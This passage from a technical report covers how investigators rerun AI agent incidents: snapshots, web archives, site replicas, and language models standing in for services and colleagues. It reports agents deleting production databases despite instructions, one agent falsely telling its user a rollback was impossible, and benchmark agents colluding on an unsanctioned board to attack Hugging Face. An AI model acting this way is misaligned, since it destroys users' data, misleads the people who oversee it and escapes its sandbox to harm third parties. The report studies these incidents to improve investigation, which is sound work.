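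The failure labels in *Who&When Pro* depend on the rebuilt state being right. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the replay uses cached observations and stops if a command raises an exception, but *Who&When Pro* doesn't report how often its replays matched the original runs. If a replay left out a file that the agent needed later, without raising an exception, the run could fail for that reason and the benchmark would record the inserted error as the cause. Running the same rebuilt prefix without the inserted error would help expose such cases.

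Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the method in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* to study what happens when software replaces part of an agent's long history with a summary. At each of 590 points where this happened in AppWorld, they continued the run several times with the fuller history and several times with the summary, for up to five actions each time. On average, the summary led to 0.108 more blocked or failed actions at the first step, or roughly one extra for every nine continuations.

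The comparison requires both sets of continuations to begin in the same world. AppWorld's own save function didn't fully preserve the state of its server, so Min and colleagues opened a fresh copy each time and re-executed the recorded commands. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined the released code and found that it checks the following fingerprint:

replay identity = SHA-256(task, dataset split, step number, recorded commands)

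The fingerprint is computed only from inputs, so two rebuilds with the same commands always get the same fingerprint, even if one command read the clock or failed halfway and left them with different data. A match shows that both rebuilds were given the same commands, but not that they reached the same state.

This probably weakens the finding only slightly. In small tests of AppWorld, Pakhomov and Nijkamp reset ten tasks repeatedly and restored five short scripts from copies, and found no differences. Min and colleagues also rebuilt both sides of the comparison in the same way, so stray differences would mostly add noise, which averages out over 590 points. But an incident investigator has only one starting state, and an error in it affects every continuation. Fingerprinting the rebuilt files and database rows would be a better check, and so would comparing every observation with the original,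 as Canale and Soulis did.

### The cost of frequent snapshots

Dong and colleagues measured several methods on recorded runs of a coding agent that searches for a solution by trying a step, going back and trying another. The table gives the mean time for each operation. CubeSandbox and E2B are sandboxes that save whole virtual machines.

| Method | Taking a snapshot | Restoring it |
|---|---|---|
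| Copy the starting files, then repeat the commands | 0.31 s, once per run | 14.2 s |
| Copy the files and save the processes with CRIU | 0.57 s | 0.61 s |
| Firecracker memory snapshot with a disk snapshot | 0.65 s | 2.57 s |
| CubeSandbox | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | 0.01 s | 0.002 s |

Prefix re-execution took 14.2 seconds. About half of that was spent repeating commands, and most of the rest restarting the agent and reloading its indexes. This is far too slow for a search that restores earlier states dozens of times, but it hardly matters to an investigator who does so a few times a week.

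For incident work, taking snapshots adds more overhead than restoring them, because they have to be taken on every run, including those in which nothing goes wrong. At E2B's speed, an agent that makes 300 tool calls would spend over five minutes on snapshots. DeltaBox takes them while the agent waits for its model to reply, so the agent loses no time. Planarian added 1–3% to the completion time of system and database administration tasks, including one in which the agent changed a remote database.

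The space needed for snapshots depends mostly on the process's memory. In the coding runs, an average step changed 12.2% of that memory but only about 0.005% of the files. If a program used 1 GB of memory and changed it at that rate, storing only the changes from each of 300 steps would take about 37 GB, while full copies would take 300 GB. Keeping file snapshots for every step would take very little space.

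Many steps don't need a snapshot. Read-only commands, such as searching a file, accounted for 77% of the checkpoints in one of DeltaBox's tests. DeltaBox can skip these checkpoints and rerun the commands if it has to return to that point. It can also delete snapshots it will never return to. An investigator would want a different rule for which snapshots to keep, since the step before an accident may look unimportant until somebody discovers the damage.

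These figures come from sandboxes with a few gigabytes of memory, and a busy production system would be harder to restore. For databases, *R3* (Li, Kraft and colleagues, 2023) evaluates a system that records an application's work so that developers can later run corrected code on the same history. Recording slowed simple lookups by up to 25% but complex transactions by less than 0.1%. Replaying the history took 11% to 78% of the original time.

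### What a copied disk leaves out

A server restored from a copied disk will normally show today's date. If the agent asks for connections in the last 90 days, the query covers a different period than it did in the incident. Setting the clock back fixes that, but it can break communication with any machine that still has the correct time, because each side may reject the other's security certificates.

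The agent's access key may have expired, or the company may have cancelled it after the incident. Some credentials work only once, and the original run has already used them. *ACRFence* treats reusing such a credential after a restoration as a separate kind of fault. Giving the agent a new key to the real account would be dangerous, since the agent might delete the database again. Investigators need a substitute that grants the same permissions inside an isolated copy of the account. If they leave out some permissions for safety, the agent may be refused access in a way that didn't happen in the original run.

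Passwords and encryption keys are often not on the disk, because programs fetch them from a separate service when they start. Without them, the restored checkout programs can't connect to crm-2. A memory snapshot, however, may contain these secrets in readable form, so anyone who receives a copy for the investigation may also be able to access the live system.

Caches can matter as much as data. When engineers moved crm-2 in the spring, some machines may have kept its old network address in memory. Restarting such a machine from its disk would clear the old address, which may have caused the monitor's false report. Even DeltaBox, which saves files and processes together, doesn't save the operating system's own state or files outside the task's folder.

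A restored server may start scheduled jobs automatically. If it was due to send invoices at 02:00 and starts up with today's date, it may treat the job as overdue and run it immediately. Disconnecting the copy from the internet before starting it keeps the invoices from reaching customers, but also cuts it off from all outside services, so somebody has to provide imitations of the ones the agent used.

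### Snapshots taken after the damage

Investigators usually arrive after other people have started repairs. By the next morning, the retailer's engineers might have restored crm-2 under a new name, cancelled the agent's key and corrected the monitor. A snapshot taken then would contain the effects of the deletion and the repairs, but not the situation in which the agent chose to delete the database. If investigators reran the agent on that snapshot, the monitor would show the connections correctly and the agent might well leave the database alone.

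In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, which hosts both the agent and the programs it writes. He reported that the agent had deleted his production database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, although he had told it to make no further changes. The agent also told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

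The rollback restored the records, but a copy of the database made afterwards would have shown little sign of what had happened. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was separating development databases from production ones. This was a sensible fix, but an agent on the updated platform would no longer have had the same direct access to live data. Investigators would have had to recreate the old setup to learn why the agent used that access.

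Copying the damaged systems before repairing them preserves logs and leftover files that a rollback might overwrite. Investigators can then restore the earlier state on separate machines, but only from backups and logs the company was already keeping. At PocketOS the agent deleted the backups along with the production database, so a company that wants to be able to rerun an incident needs to keep at least one backup that the agent's credentials don't give access to.

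## How can web pages and third-party services be put back?

The retailer can restore crm-2 from its own backups, but the monitoring service and the cloud provider's price list are on other companies' servers. The retailer can't copy those servers, and their owners can change them without notice. Investigators therefore need a substitute, which they can get by replaying recorded exchanges, taking pages from a web archive, building a working replica of a site, or having a language model imitate the service.

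### What a response depends on

Two people who send the same request to a web service may get different responses. In simplified form, the response is

r = f(q, a, l, t, h)

where q is the request, a the account that sent it, l the sender's location, t the time, and h everything that the agent and other users did on the service earlier. A cloud provider may show different prices in different countries. A report on the last 90 days depends on t, and a bank balance depends on h. The function f is the provider's own code, which investigators normally can't see and which may have changed since the incident.

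Public pages also change a lot. Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016), in *Scholarly Context Adrift*, found that the content at over 75% of the web references they studied in scholarly papers had changed since the paper cited it. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of web tasks for agents expired within a year.

Many services stop working. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested the online services behind ToolBench, a benchmark published in 2023, and only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. When they reran four of the benchmark's agent set-ups, all four scored lower than in the original paper. Scores also fell substantially when they deliberately disabled some of the working services, so failed services could explain at least part of the decline. An investigator who reran an agent after some of its services had stopped working might easily blame the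 model for the difference.

### The case against using the live service

Querying the real service again will return today's data, which may reflect the engineers' repairs to the monitor.

The service may also refuse requests. In tests for *WebHarbor* (2026), a collection of imitation websites, bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in one live-web benchmark, and 22% of the tasks in another were out of date because the sites had changed. *TimeWarp* (2026) predicts that measures against bots will become stricter. Rate limits are a particular problem for reruns, because 20 continuations from the same restored state send 20 times the original traffic. If the service starts refusing requests after the twelfth continuation, the last eight run under different conditions from the first twelve. The provider's terms of use may also forbid automated access or test accounts.

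The most serious objection is that the agent may repeat the harm. In the earlier example, the restored agent deleted crm-2 in 16 of 20 continuations. If each of those had run against a live customer account, there would have been 16 more deletions. Allowing only requests that read data is safer, but opening a page can still mark a message as read or use up a one-time link.

Investigators can reasonably use a live query for content that can't have changed, such as a numbered release of a software package, if they can check its fingerprint against the original. For most other content, they need one of the substitutes.

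### Recorded HTTP exchanges

Browsers and other programs communicate with web servers through HTTP, a protocol of requests and responses. VCR, a library for the programming language Ruby, intercepts a program's HTTP requests and saves each one with its response in a file called a cassette. Programmers use cassettes to test software without contacting real services. Similar libraries exist for other languages.

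A cassette preserves exactly what the service sent, including status codes and oddly worded error messages that someone writing fake responses wouldn't think of. It has the limits of any log replay, and some of VCR's settings add others. By default, VCR matches requests by their method and address and ignores their content, so a request to pay $30 can receive the recorded response to a request to pay $300. One recording mode sends any unmatched request to the real service, so an investigator has to check that this mode is off. Cassettes also miss traffic that didn't pass through the program. If the model's provider runs web searches on its own servers, the cassette won't contain the pages those searches opened.

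An agent that uses a browser needs a fuller recording, because one page may require dozens of requests. Two common formats are HAR (HTTP Archive) and WARC (Web ARChive). To replay a page, software gives the browser the stored files, and the browser runs the page's code again. *Web Execution Bundles* (Hantke, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) explains why the result can differ from the original. The code may read the clock or draw a random number, and browsers change over time. Before 2015, the Chromium browser ran insecure scripts on secure pages, but later versions block them, so an older page may lose part of its content when replayed. Keeping a copy of the agent's browser with the recording avoids differences caused by browser changes.

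### Server-side memory

A service with memory does two things when it receives a request: it returns a response and it may change its own state. If s is the state before the request and s′ the state afterwards,

(r, s′) = F(s, q).

A recording contains a service's responses but not its updated internal state. Suppose an agent with access to a company's bank account checks the balance, writes an email and checks the balance again. Investigators then change one detail and rerun the agent, and this time it pays a $30 invoice between the two checks. The recorded response to the second check doesn't reflect that payment.

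| Request | Original run | Rerun with recorded responses | What the bank would return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check balance | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Pay $30 | Not requested | No recording, so somebody writes "paid" | "Paid" |
| Check balance | $100 | $100 | $70 |

The last request is identical to one in the log, so the software finds a match and raises no error. But the recorded balance of $100 is wrong, because the rerun has made a payment that the original run didn't. The agent may conclude that the payment failed and send it again. An investigator might then report that the agent makes reckless duplicate payments, when it was responding sensibly to a false balance.

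A recorded response to a read is safe to reuse only if the rerun has made the same relevant changes as the original run, in the same order. Once the agent makes a new change, the rerun needs a model of the service to work out how that change would affect every later response. The model can be as simple as a short program that tracks one balance.

### Web archives

If nobody recorded the page that an agent saw, a web archive may have a copy. Archives collect pages with programs called crawlers and usually store them in WARC format. Most public archives support the Memento protocol, which lets a program add a date to an ordinary request and receive a copy from around that date, along with its capture date. *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (Aturban, Klein and colleagues, 2023) describes tools that use the protocol to search many archives at once. The retailer's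 investigators could request the price list as it was on the afternoon of the deletion, though the closest copy might have been captured three weeks earlier.

The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) reports that the Wayback Machine had copies of about 72% of a large sample of web addresses. Another 18% were still live but not archived, and about 10% had been lost. A page counts as archived in these figures even if its only copy is from years before the incident.

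#### Pages made of parts from different dates

A web page usually consists of a main file and many others, such as images, style sheets and scripts. A web archive may capture these files at different times, but it labels the whole page with the capture time of the main file. When someone opens the page, the archive loads the copy of each other file captured closest to that time. The combined files may form a page that never existed, much like the mismatched copies of the orders database and the invoice files.

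Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel (2014), in *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence*, examined an archived weather forecast from December 2004. One of its images came from almost two months earlier, and the archive had never captured another. They call an embedded file coherent if it existed in its archived form when the archive captured the main file. Dates can sometimes settle this. Suppose the archive captured the main file at time t and an image at time c, and the image's server reported that the image last changed at time m. Then:

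- if m ≤ t ≤ c, the image is coherent, because it already existed at t and hadn't changed by c;
- if m > t, it is a violation, because that version didn't exist yet;
- if c < t, it may or may not be coherent, because the image could have changed between c and t.

A larger study, *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2015), found that at most 38.7% of archived pages were coherent and at most 17.9% were both coherent and complete. Combining several archives filled in more of the missing files but made coherence worse, so an investigator who wants a complete page may end up with a less accurate one.

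Many of these mismatches, such as an old logo, would make no difference to an agent, but an old price table could mislead it. Many modern pages load their data separately from their text, often as JSON, so a replayed page can combine the right layout with data from another day. *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (2023) describes this problem in web archives. Investigators should therefore check the capture date of the particular file that contains the fact the agent relied on.

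Archived pages can also vary between visits. Aturban and colleagues downloaded 16,627 of them 39 times each over 442 days and computed a fingerprint of each page with all its parts. The fingerprint changed at least once for 88.45% of the pages. A change in the archive's own banner is enough to change the fingerprint, so the visible content may have changed on fewer pages. Still, this variation is a good reason to download the page once and use that copy in every continuation.

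#### What an archived page can't do

An archive rarely has pages that require a login, and it can't process a new order or search. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026) warns that a saved page may not reproduce the real service's authentication, remote requests, timers or state changes. Some interactions still work because part of a page's code runs in the browser. *WARC-Bench* (2025) uses archived sites to test agents on small tasks such as picking a date from a calendar or typing a word into a spreadsheet cell.

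The archive's software can also affect the agent. It rewrites links to point to the archive, and it may add a banner with the capture date. Either change would be a simulation cue, a detail from which the agent can tell that its surroundings are imitated. To avoid this, investigators can undo these changes and serve the page from a local machine under its original address.

### Working replicas

A replica is a new program that looks and behaves like a website but runs on the investigators' own machines. Since it has its own database, it can save changes such as a payment or a deleted record, and investigators can reset it between runs. WebArena, an influential benchmark from 2024, has four self-contained web applications and 812 tasks, according to *WebForge*. Its successors imitate many more sites.

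*WebHarbor* contains 153 website replicas, which 57 contributors built over about five months. Coding agents explored each real site and wrote the replica, and people then compared the two and carried out tasks from start to finish. These human checks were necessary because, in a pilot with 26 sites, 13 replicas had visual defects and 14 had broken or shallow interactions. Resetting a replica takes about seven seconds.

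Four agents scored between 4.4 and 18.8 points higher on replicas than on the corresponding live sites. Their ranking stayed the same, which is reassuring for a benchmark, but the gaps between them changed considerably. GPT-5.1 trailed a smaller specialised agent by 18.2 points on the live sites and by only 3.8 on the replicas. *WebHarbor* attributes the higher scores to the absence of outdated tasks and blocked access. Replicas may also be easier because they are simpler, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations. For an investigator estimating how often an agent does something harmful, a change of this size in scores could matter more than the ranking.

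*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole process. Model calls cost a recorded average of $2.63 per site, which is cheap enough to build a replica for a single incident. On five sites that both *WebAnything* and *WebHarbor* had copied, people who didn't know which replica was which judged that the *WebAnything* version looked closer to the original in 12 of 14 comparisons, with two ties. But it passed only 63.3% of the interaction tests, compared with 76.7% for *WebHarbor*. The program that builds a replica is also unreliable at checking it. Its own checks passed in 219 of 229 cases, but a separate checker found discrepancies in 39.

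Both projects work from what a browser can observe, so they can't reproduce rules on the provider's servers, such as a bank's criteria for holding a payment for review. They also copy the site as it is now, so investigators have to use the agent's log and any archived pages to restore the content from the time of the incident.

Anyone rebuilding a site must also decide how much of it to build. *WebHarbor* includes only what its tasks need, plus some plausible alternatives, because copying a whole site like Amazon would be impractical. In a rerun, the agent chooses where to go and may open a page that nobody built, and an error page there would change the experiment.

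Replicas can also be too reliable to reproduce an incident. *WAREX* (2025) points out that self-hosted benchmarks assume perfectly functioning sites and a stable network. If the original agent skipped a check because a page timed out, the replica has to time out as well. *WAREX* intercepts network traffic to add such failures without changing the site or the agent.

### Services imitated by a language model

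Each service's replica takes work to build, but a language model can imitate any service that has written documentation, including one that no longer exists. *StableToolBench* combines this kind of imitation with recorded responses. When an agent calls a service, the software first looks for a stored response to the same request. If there is none, it tries the real service. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response based on the documentation and up to five real examples, and the software stores it for next time.

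An investigator would have to remove the middle step, because it contacts the live service. The store also matches requests only by tool and arguments, so it would return the same out-of-date bank balance as a cassette would.

#### How accurate the imitations are

Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, trained a small model to imitate more than 7,000 real services, using about 95,000 requests and responses. They compared its responses with the real ones using BLEU, which measures overlap in short sequences of words on a scale from 0 to 100. The model scored 74 to 86 on services it had seen in training but only 35.6 on successful calls to new ones. GPT-4o, which had no such training, scored between 10 and 15 on all of these. In a separate test of 158 tasks, agents completed about as many with the trained model's responses as with the real services, and fewer with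 GPT-4o's responses. A model can imitate a service well if it has plenty of past traffic to learn from, but an investigator may have only the few exchanges in the log.

How well a model can imitate a service also depends on the type of service. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports how well 16 models imitated seven kinds of environment, with another model scoring each response against the real one. The best score was 70.1 out of 100 for general tool calls but 37.8 for web search, where the content keeps changing. For some material that existed before the run, such as a file the agent didn't create, the scoring accepts any plausible version. That may be good enough for training, but an investigator needs to know what the real file contained if the agent acted on it.

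Models are much worse at updating a simulated service's state than at writing its responses. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by giving them the service's exact state, its program code and one call, and asking for the response and the new state. All seven got the new state right in at least 99% of calls that changed nothing, but in only 10% to 23% of calls that changed something. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4.

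| Values changed by the call | Visible response exactly right | New state exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 100% |
| 1–2 | 80% | 40% |
| 3–6 | 75% | 17.5% |
| 7–12 | 74% | 26% |

An agent sees only the response, so it might read that a payment succeeded while the imitated bank fails to reduce the balance. For four of the models, 50–64% of the failures on calls that should have changed at least three values came with a perfectly correct response. Exact matching makes the results look somewhat worse than they are, because a model can't predict a timestamp that the real program takes from the clock. The models also ran without extended reasoning. But the test was easier than a real rerun, where investigators rarely have a provider's code or its exact state, and an error in one step would carry over to the next.

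#### Giving the imitation a memory

Without an explicit record of the service's state, the simulator may invent an account or a transaction, and later responses then build on the invention. One remedy is to keep such a record and require every response to agree with it. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) allows a fact into the record only if it was there at the start or an authorised tool call created it.

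The quality of the record depends on the facts investigators put into it. When *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) deliberately removed known facts about the system from its scenarios, the simulator made up substantially more of its responses. For an outside service, often only the provider knows the missing facts.

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) describes a simulator that is instructed to reuse results from a reference conversation if it contains any, and otherwise to generate "reasonable results". With the incident's log as the reference, the recorded part would stay close to the original. But the agent might make a query that isn't in the log, such as querying the monitor for the machines connected to crm-2. "None" and a list of three checkout servers are both reasonable responses, and the agent's next action may depend on which one the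 simulator returns. Investigators can try both, and if the agent behaves the same way in each case, they don't need to know which is right.

Ordinary code is better than a language model for anything that has to be exact. For example, a program that subtracts each payment from a stored balance will return the same result every time the incident is rerun. *MCP-Persona* (2026) imitates personal apps with programs based on how the real tools behave. To test these programs fairly, the researchers inferred the app's state before the call from each real trace and loaded that state into the imitation. A simulator based on documentation alone returned generic errors instead of the real server's specific codes. For an incident, investigators could write a small program for the balances, permissions and records that matter, and use a language model only for loosely worded text.

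### What the provider could add

The provider's own records can fill gaps that no outside substitute can. The monitoring company could look up which network address it was checking for crm-2, when that setting last changed, and which version of its software produced the report. This would show whether the false report came from checking the old address or from a fault in the service.

The underlying data is more useful than a log of the agent's past requests. If the monitoring company still has its measurements for each address, it can calculate what it would have returned for a different period or database. It could also run an isolated copy of the old version of its service on the old data. That would be the most faithful substitute, but it takes effort, and the company would have to keep other customers' data out of the copy.

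Even a complete history doesn't guarantee a correct reconstruction. MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, keeps every revision of its pages and images, but Jones, Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Bringing Web Time Travel to MediaWiki*, found that their extension for viewing old pages combined the old text with the current images. If the retailer's wiki identified crm-2 as the live system only in a diagram, an investigator who opened the old page might see a version of the diagram corrected after the deletion.

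## How can the replies of people and other agents be reproduced?

Before it deleted crm-2, the agent asked for permission in the team's chat, and a colleague answered "fine by me". Her answer depended on what she knew that afternoon, which database she had in mind and how carefully she was reading. Investigators can restore the chat software and every message in it, but they can't return her to that state of mind, because she now knows that the deletion destroyed the customer records.

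To rerun an incident in which a person replied to the agent, investigators need a way to reproduce that person's replies. They can reuse the recorded reply, write rules that produce replies, have a language model play the person, or ask the person what they would have said.

### Reusing the recorded reply

If the agent words its question differently in a rerun, "fine by me" can mean something else.

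| The agent's message in the rerun | What "fine by me" would mean |
|---|---|
| "crm-2 looks unused. OK if I delete it?" | The same as in the original run |
| "crm-2 looks unused. OK if I leave it until Monday?" | Permission to wait |
| "crm-2, the customer database, looks unused. OK if I delete it?" | Permission that she might not have given |
| "Is crm-2 the live database or the test copy?" | Nothing |

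Adding "the customer database" causes the most trouble, because "fine by me" still reads naturally as a reply. But if she had mistaken crm-2 for a test copy, the added phrase might have made her object.

Reviewers should check whether the new message gives the recipient a fact or a choice that the original didn't, because software that compares wording can't identify which differences matter. The reviewers shouldn't know what the investigators expect to find, because it is easy to accept messages that suit a theory.

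Throwing away the continuations that fail the test would bias the result. Suppose the agent asks the original question in 12 of 20 continuations, gets the recorded reply and deletes crm-2 every time. In the other eight it mentions the customer records, so the investigators have no usable reply. If they drop those eight, the deletion rate is 100%, but only because they kept the runs in which the agent behaved as it did originally. If x is the unknown share of the eight that would have ended in deletion, the true rate is

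(12 + 8x)/20,

which lies between 60% and 100%. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting 100%.

The delay before a reply matters too. If the colleague took four minutes to answer, the agent may have looked at something else while it waited, but replay software might deliver her answer at once.

### Replies written by rule

An investigator could write a rule that the colleague approves any request to delete something "unused", but asks for details if the message mentions customers. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes early simulated users as following rigid rules of this kind. Under such a rule, the same message always gets the same reply, so differences between continuations can't come from the colleague.

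A rule makes the investigator's guess about her part of the result. If the rule approves every deletion, the rerun can't show whether a clearer question would have saved the database. Rules work better for testing extremes. Investigators could write one rule that approves everything and another that objects to everything. If the agent deletes crm-2 even after an objection, the deletion didn't depend on her approval.

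### A language model in the colleague's place

A language model can respond to messages nobody anticipated. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats a user's reply like a web page or a tool's output, as something a model predicts from the current state and the agent's action. As with an imitated service, the prediction depends on knowing the state. But part of a person's state is in her head, and investigators can't copy that part or write it out in full.

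The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used simulated software maintainers when it replayed one of its own incidents, but most of the evidence on how well models imitate people comes from customer service. The usual set-up comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer from a written scenario. The agent must get information and authorisation from this customer while following the company's policies. A program then checks whether the final state of the database is correct.

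*τ²-Bench* (2025) gives tools to both the simulated user and the agent, so that both can act on a shared environment. In its telecoms tasks, the user can check a device and report what it shows, so the model playing the user doesn't have to invent those facts. A simulated colleague at the retailer could look up crm-2 in the cloud account in the same way. But if the real colleague answered without looking, giving the simulated one that tool would make the rerun less accurate.

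#### Simulated customers compared with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks. They kept the agent the same and compared these conversations with those of 31 language-model users. For each measured behaviour, they scored the similarity between a model's rate M and the human rate H as

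100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H),

which gives 100 for identical rates. The table shows some of the differences for GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

By this formula, GPT-4o would score about 48 for politeness and 7 for short messages. It almost never writes replies like "Fine by me."

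Zhou and colleagues combined four groups of such scores with two other measures, how often the agent succeeded and how users rated it afterwards, into a score out of 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people, but did better with most of the general-purpose models simulating users. It reached 77.8% with the most favourable ones, which volunteered information early and rarely complained about mistakes.

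Some of this cooperation may come from the instructions. The guidelines for simulated users in *InfoPO* (2026), a project on training agents, include the instruction to "be helpful and cooperative". But changing the instructions doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings, its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6, even though some behaviours became more human.

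Using a stronger model doesn't reliably help either, and training on human conversations has had mixed results. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Li and colleagues, 2025) used 384,000 existing conversations to train a model, UserLM-8B, to write the user's side. UserLM-8B scored only 62.0 in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues. It sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent, which in a rerun would be an obvious sign that the user was simulated.

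These scores compare averages over many conversations, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can predict a particular person's answer. The human participants were also paid to act out a scenario and had nothing at stake. A colleague approving a deletion is in a different situation from a customer returning shoes, and Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to coding or other settings.

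#### How a simulated person can change the apparent cause

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They also varied the model playing the customer while keeping GPT-4o as the agent. The agent completed 67.0% of the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. An investigator could mistake a difference of that size for the effect of a change to the agent.

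The human part of the study used 18 tasks on which the agent's success with simulated customers ranged from none to all of five runs. The simulated average was 50% by design, and the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants. The averages were similar, but the simulated results were too low on some tasks and too high on others. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Some of this difference is probably chance, since an agent that fails a task five times in a row may well succeed on a later attempt.

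The simulation also matched some groups of people better than others. The gap between simulated and human success, averaged across difficulty levels, was 11.7 percentage points for American speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

The most important result for incident work comes from Seshadri and colleagues, who read 45 failed conversations of each kind, matched for difficulty, and judged who had caused each failure.

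| Who caused the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| The customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Something else | 8.9% | 2.2% |

More of the failures started with real customers, who misunderstood instructions or followed only part of them. Simulated customers were more precise, so the agent's own errors were the main cause of failure. The samples are small and the researchers made the judgements themselves, but the difference is large. Investigators who replace a confused colleague with a precise model could find a fault in the agent and miss the misunderstanding that led to the original harm.

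This could make the deletion in the crm-2 case more or less likely. A cooperative stand-in might approve the deletion more readily than the real colleague would have. But it might also ask which database the agent means, and the answer could prevent the deletion. Simulated customers in the study asked questions in 18.8% of their messages, compared with 9.8% for people.

#### Testing the stand-in

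*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) distinguishes between checking whether a simulator behaves like a person and checking whether it is useful for evaluating agents. It describes one method, CUE, that tests whether simulated users reproduce the successes and failures of real interactions. Investigators of a single incident can run a similar test on a small scale. The retailer's chat may contain dozens of earlier requests that the colleague approved, questioned or ignored. Investigators could use half of them to write the model's instructions, then check how well the model predicts how she responded to the rest.

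They should also give the stand-in the agent's original message many times. If the stand-in approves the deletion in only 1 of 20 attempts, it probably imitates the colleague poorly or lacks something she knew. Approval in 10 or 19 attempts would be harder to judge, because the real colleague answered only once. Whatever the result, rerunning the incident with several models in her place would show whether the conclusion depends on the choice of model.

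### Interviewing the person

The colleague can report things about her own thinking that no simulator could infer, but she now knows how the incident turned out. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events and told some of them the outcome. Those people rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

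If investigators ask the colleague whether she would have objected to a message that mentioned customer records, she may sincerely say yes because the danger now seems obvious. She may also worry about being blamed. Both effects would make that message look like a better safeguard than it would have been.

People can answer questions about what happened more reliably than questions about what would have happened. Investigators can ask what she thought crm-2 was, whether she opened the wiki and what else she was doing, then compare her answers with browser records and other messages from that afternoon. It helps to ask her before she reads the incident report, since people may later confuse what they knew with what they read.

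To test whether a different message would have changed the reply, investigators could show requests to engineers who haven't heard about the incident. Half would see the original request and half the revised one, each hidden among harmless requests. If 14 of 20 approve the original and only 5 of 20 approve the revision, the wording probably matters. This measures how engineers at the company tend to respond, which is usually what matters for prevention, but it doesn't show what this particular colleague would have written.

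### Other agents

Other agents can send messages, edit shared files and use up limited resources, so they belong to the external state too. They are easier to restore than people in one respect, because investigators who still have an agent's model and its history up to a given step can restart the agent from that step with no memory of later events.

But each agent's actions affect what the others see. Suppose a second agent at the retailer uses crm-2 for a sales report and posts a message when it finishes. The message may prevent the first agent from deleting the database, but only if it appears before that agent decides to do so. Two agents that take ten actions each can interleave them in 184,756 orders. Most of these orders lead to the same result, but investigators can't know which differences matter without a record of who read what, and when.

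#### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, and many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated their behavior with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents came to share an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

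When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined in. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". If investigators reran that agent with an empty board, its task would still be impossible, but it would not see any peers taking part in the attack.

The board also let agents use access and tools that others had found, so they could do things they couldn't have done alone. An agent that didn't attack when run alone might therefore have been unwilling or just unable. To find out which, investigators could give some copies of the agent the full board, others a board without any sign that peers were attacking, and others the same tools with no board.

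The agents' reasoning gives only a partial answer. METR had a model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model found an interest in how the benchmark scored them in 97 cases, an assignment or division of labour in 25, and a wish to help peers in 21. METR didn't check these labels closely, and an agent's stated motive doesn't show whether it would have joined without the board. Comparing transcripts can't settle this either, because OpenAI selected most of them by searching for agents that had used the board.

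Other agents sometimes prevented harm. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. In another case, an agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when nobody did. If a rerun paused the other agents or ran them more slowly, their silence would look like consent.

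Investigators could run one agent live against the recorded board, but only until it asked the others a new question. Running the other agents live too would solve that problem, but it would be expensive because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. METR's analysis alone used about $400,000 worth of model access.

#### The records METR had

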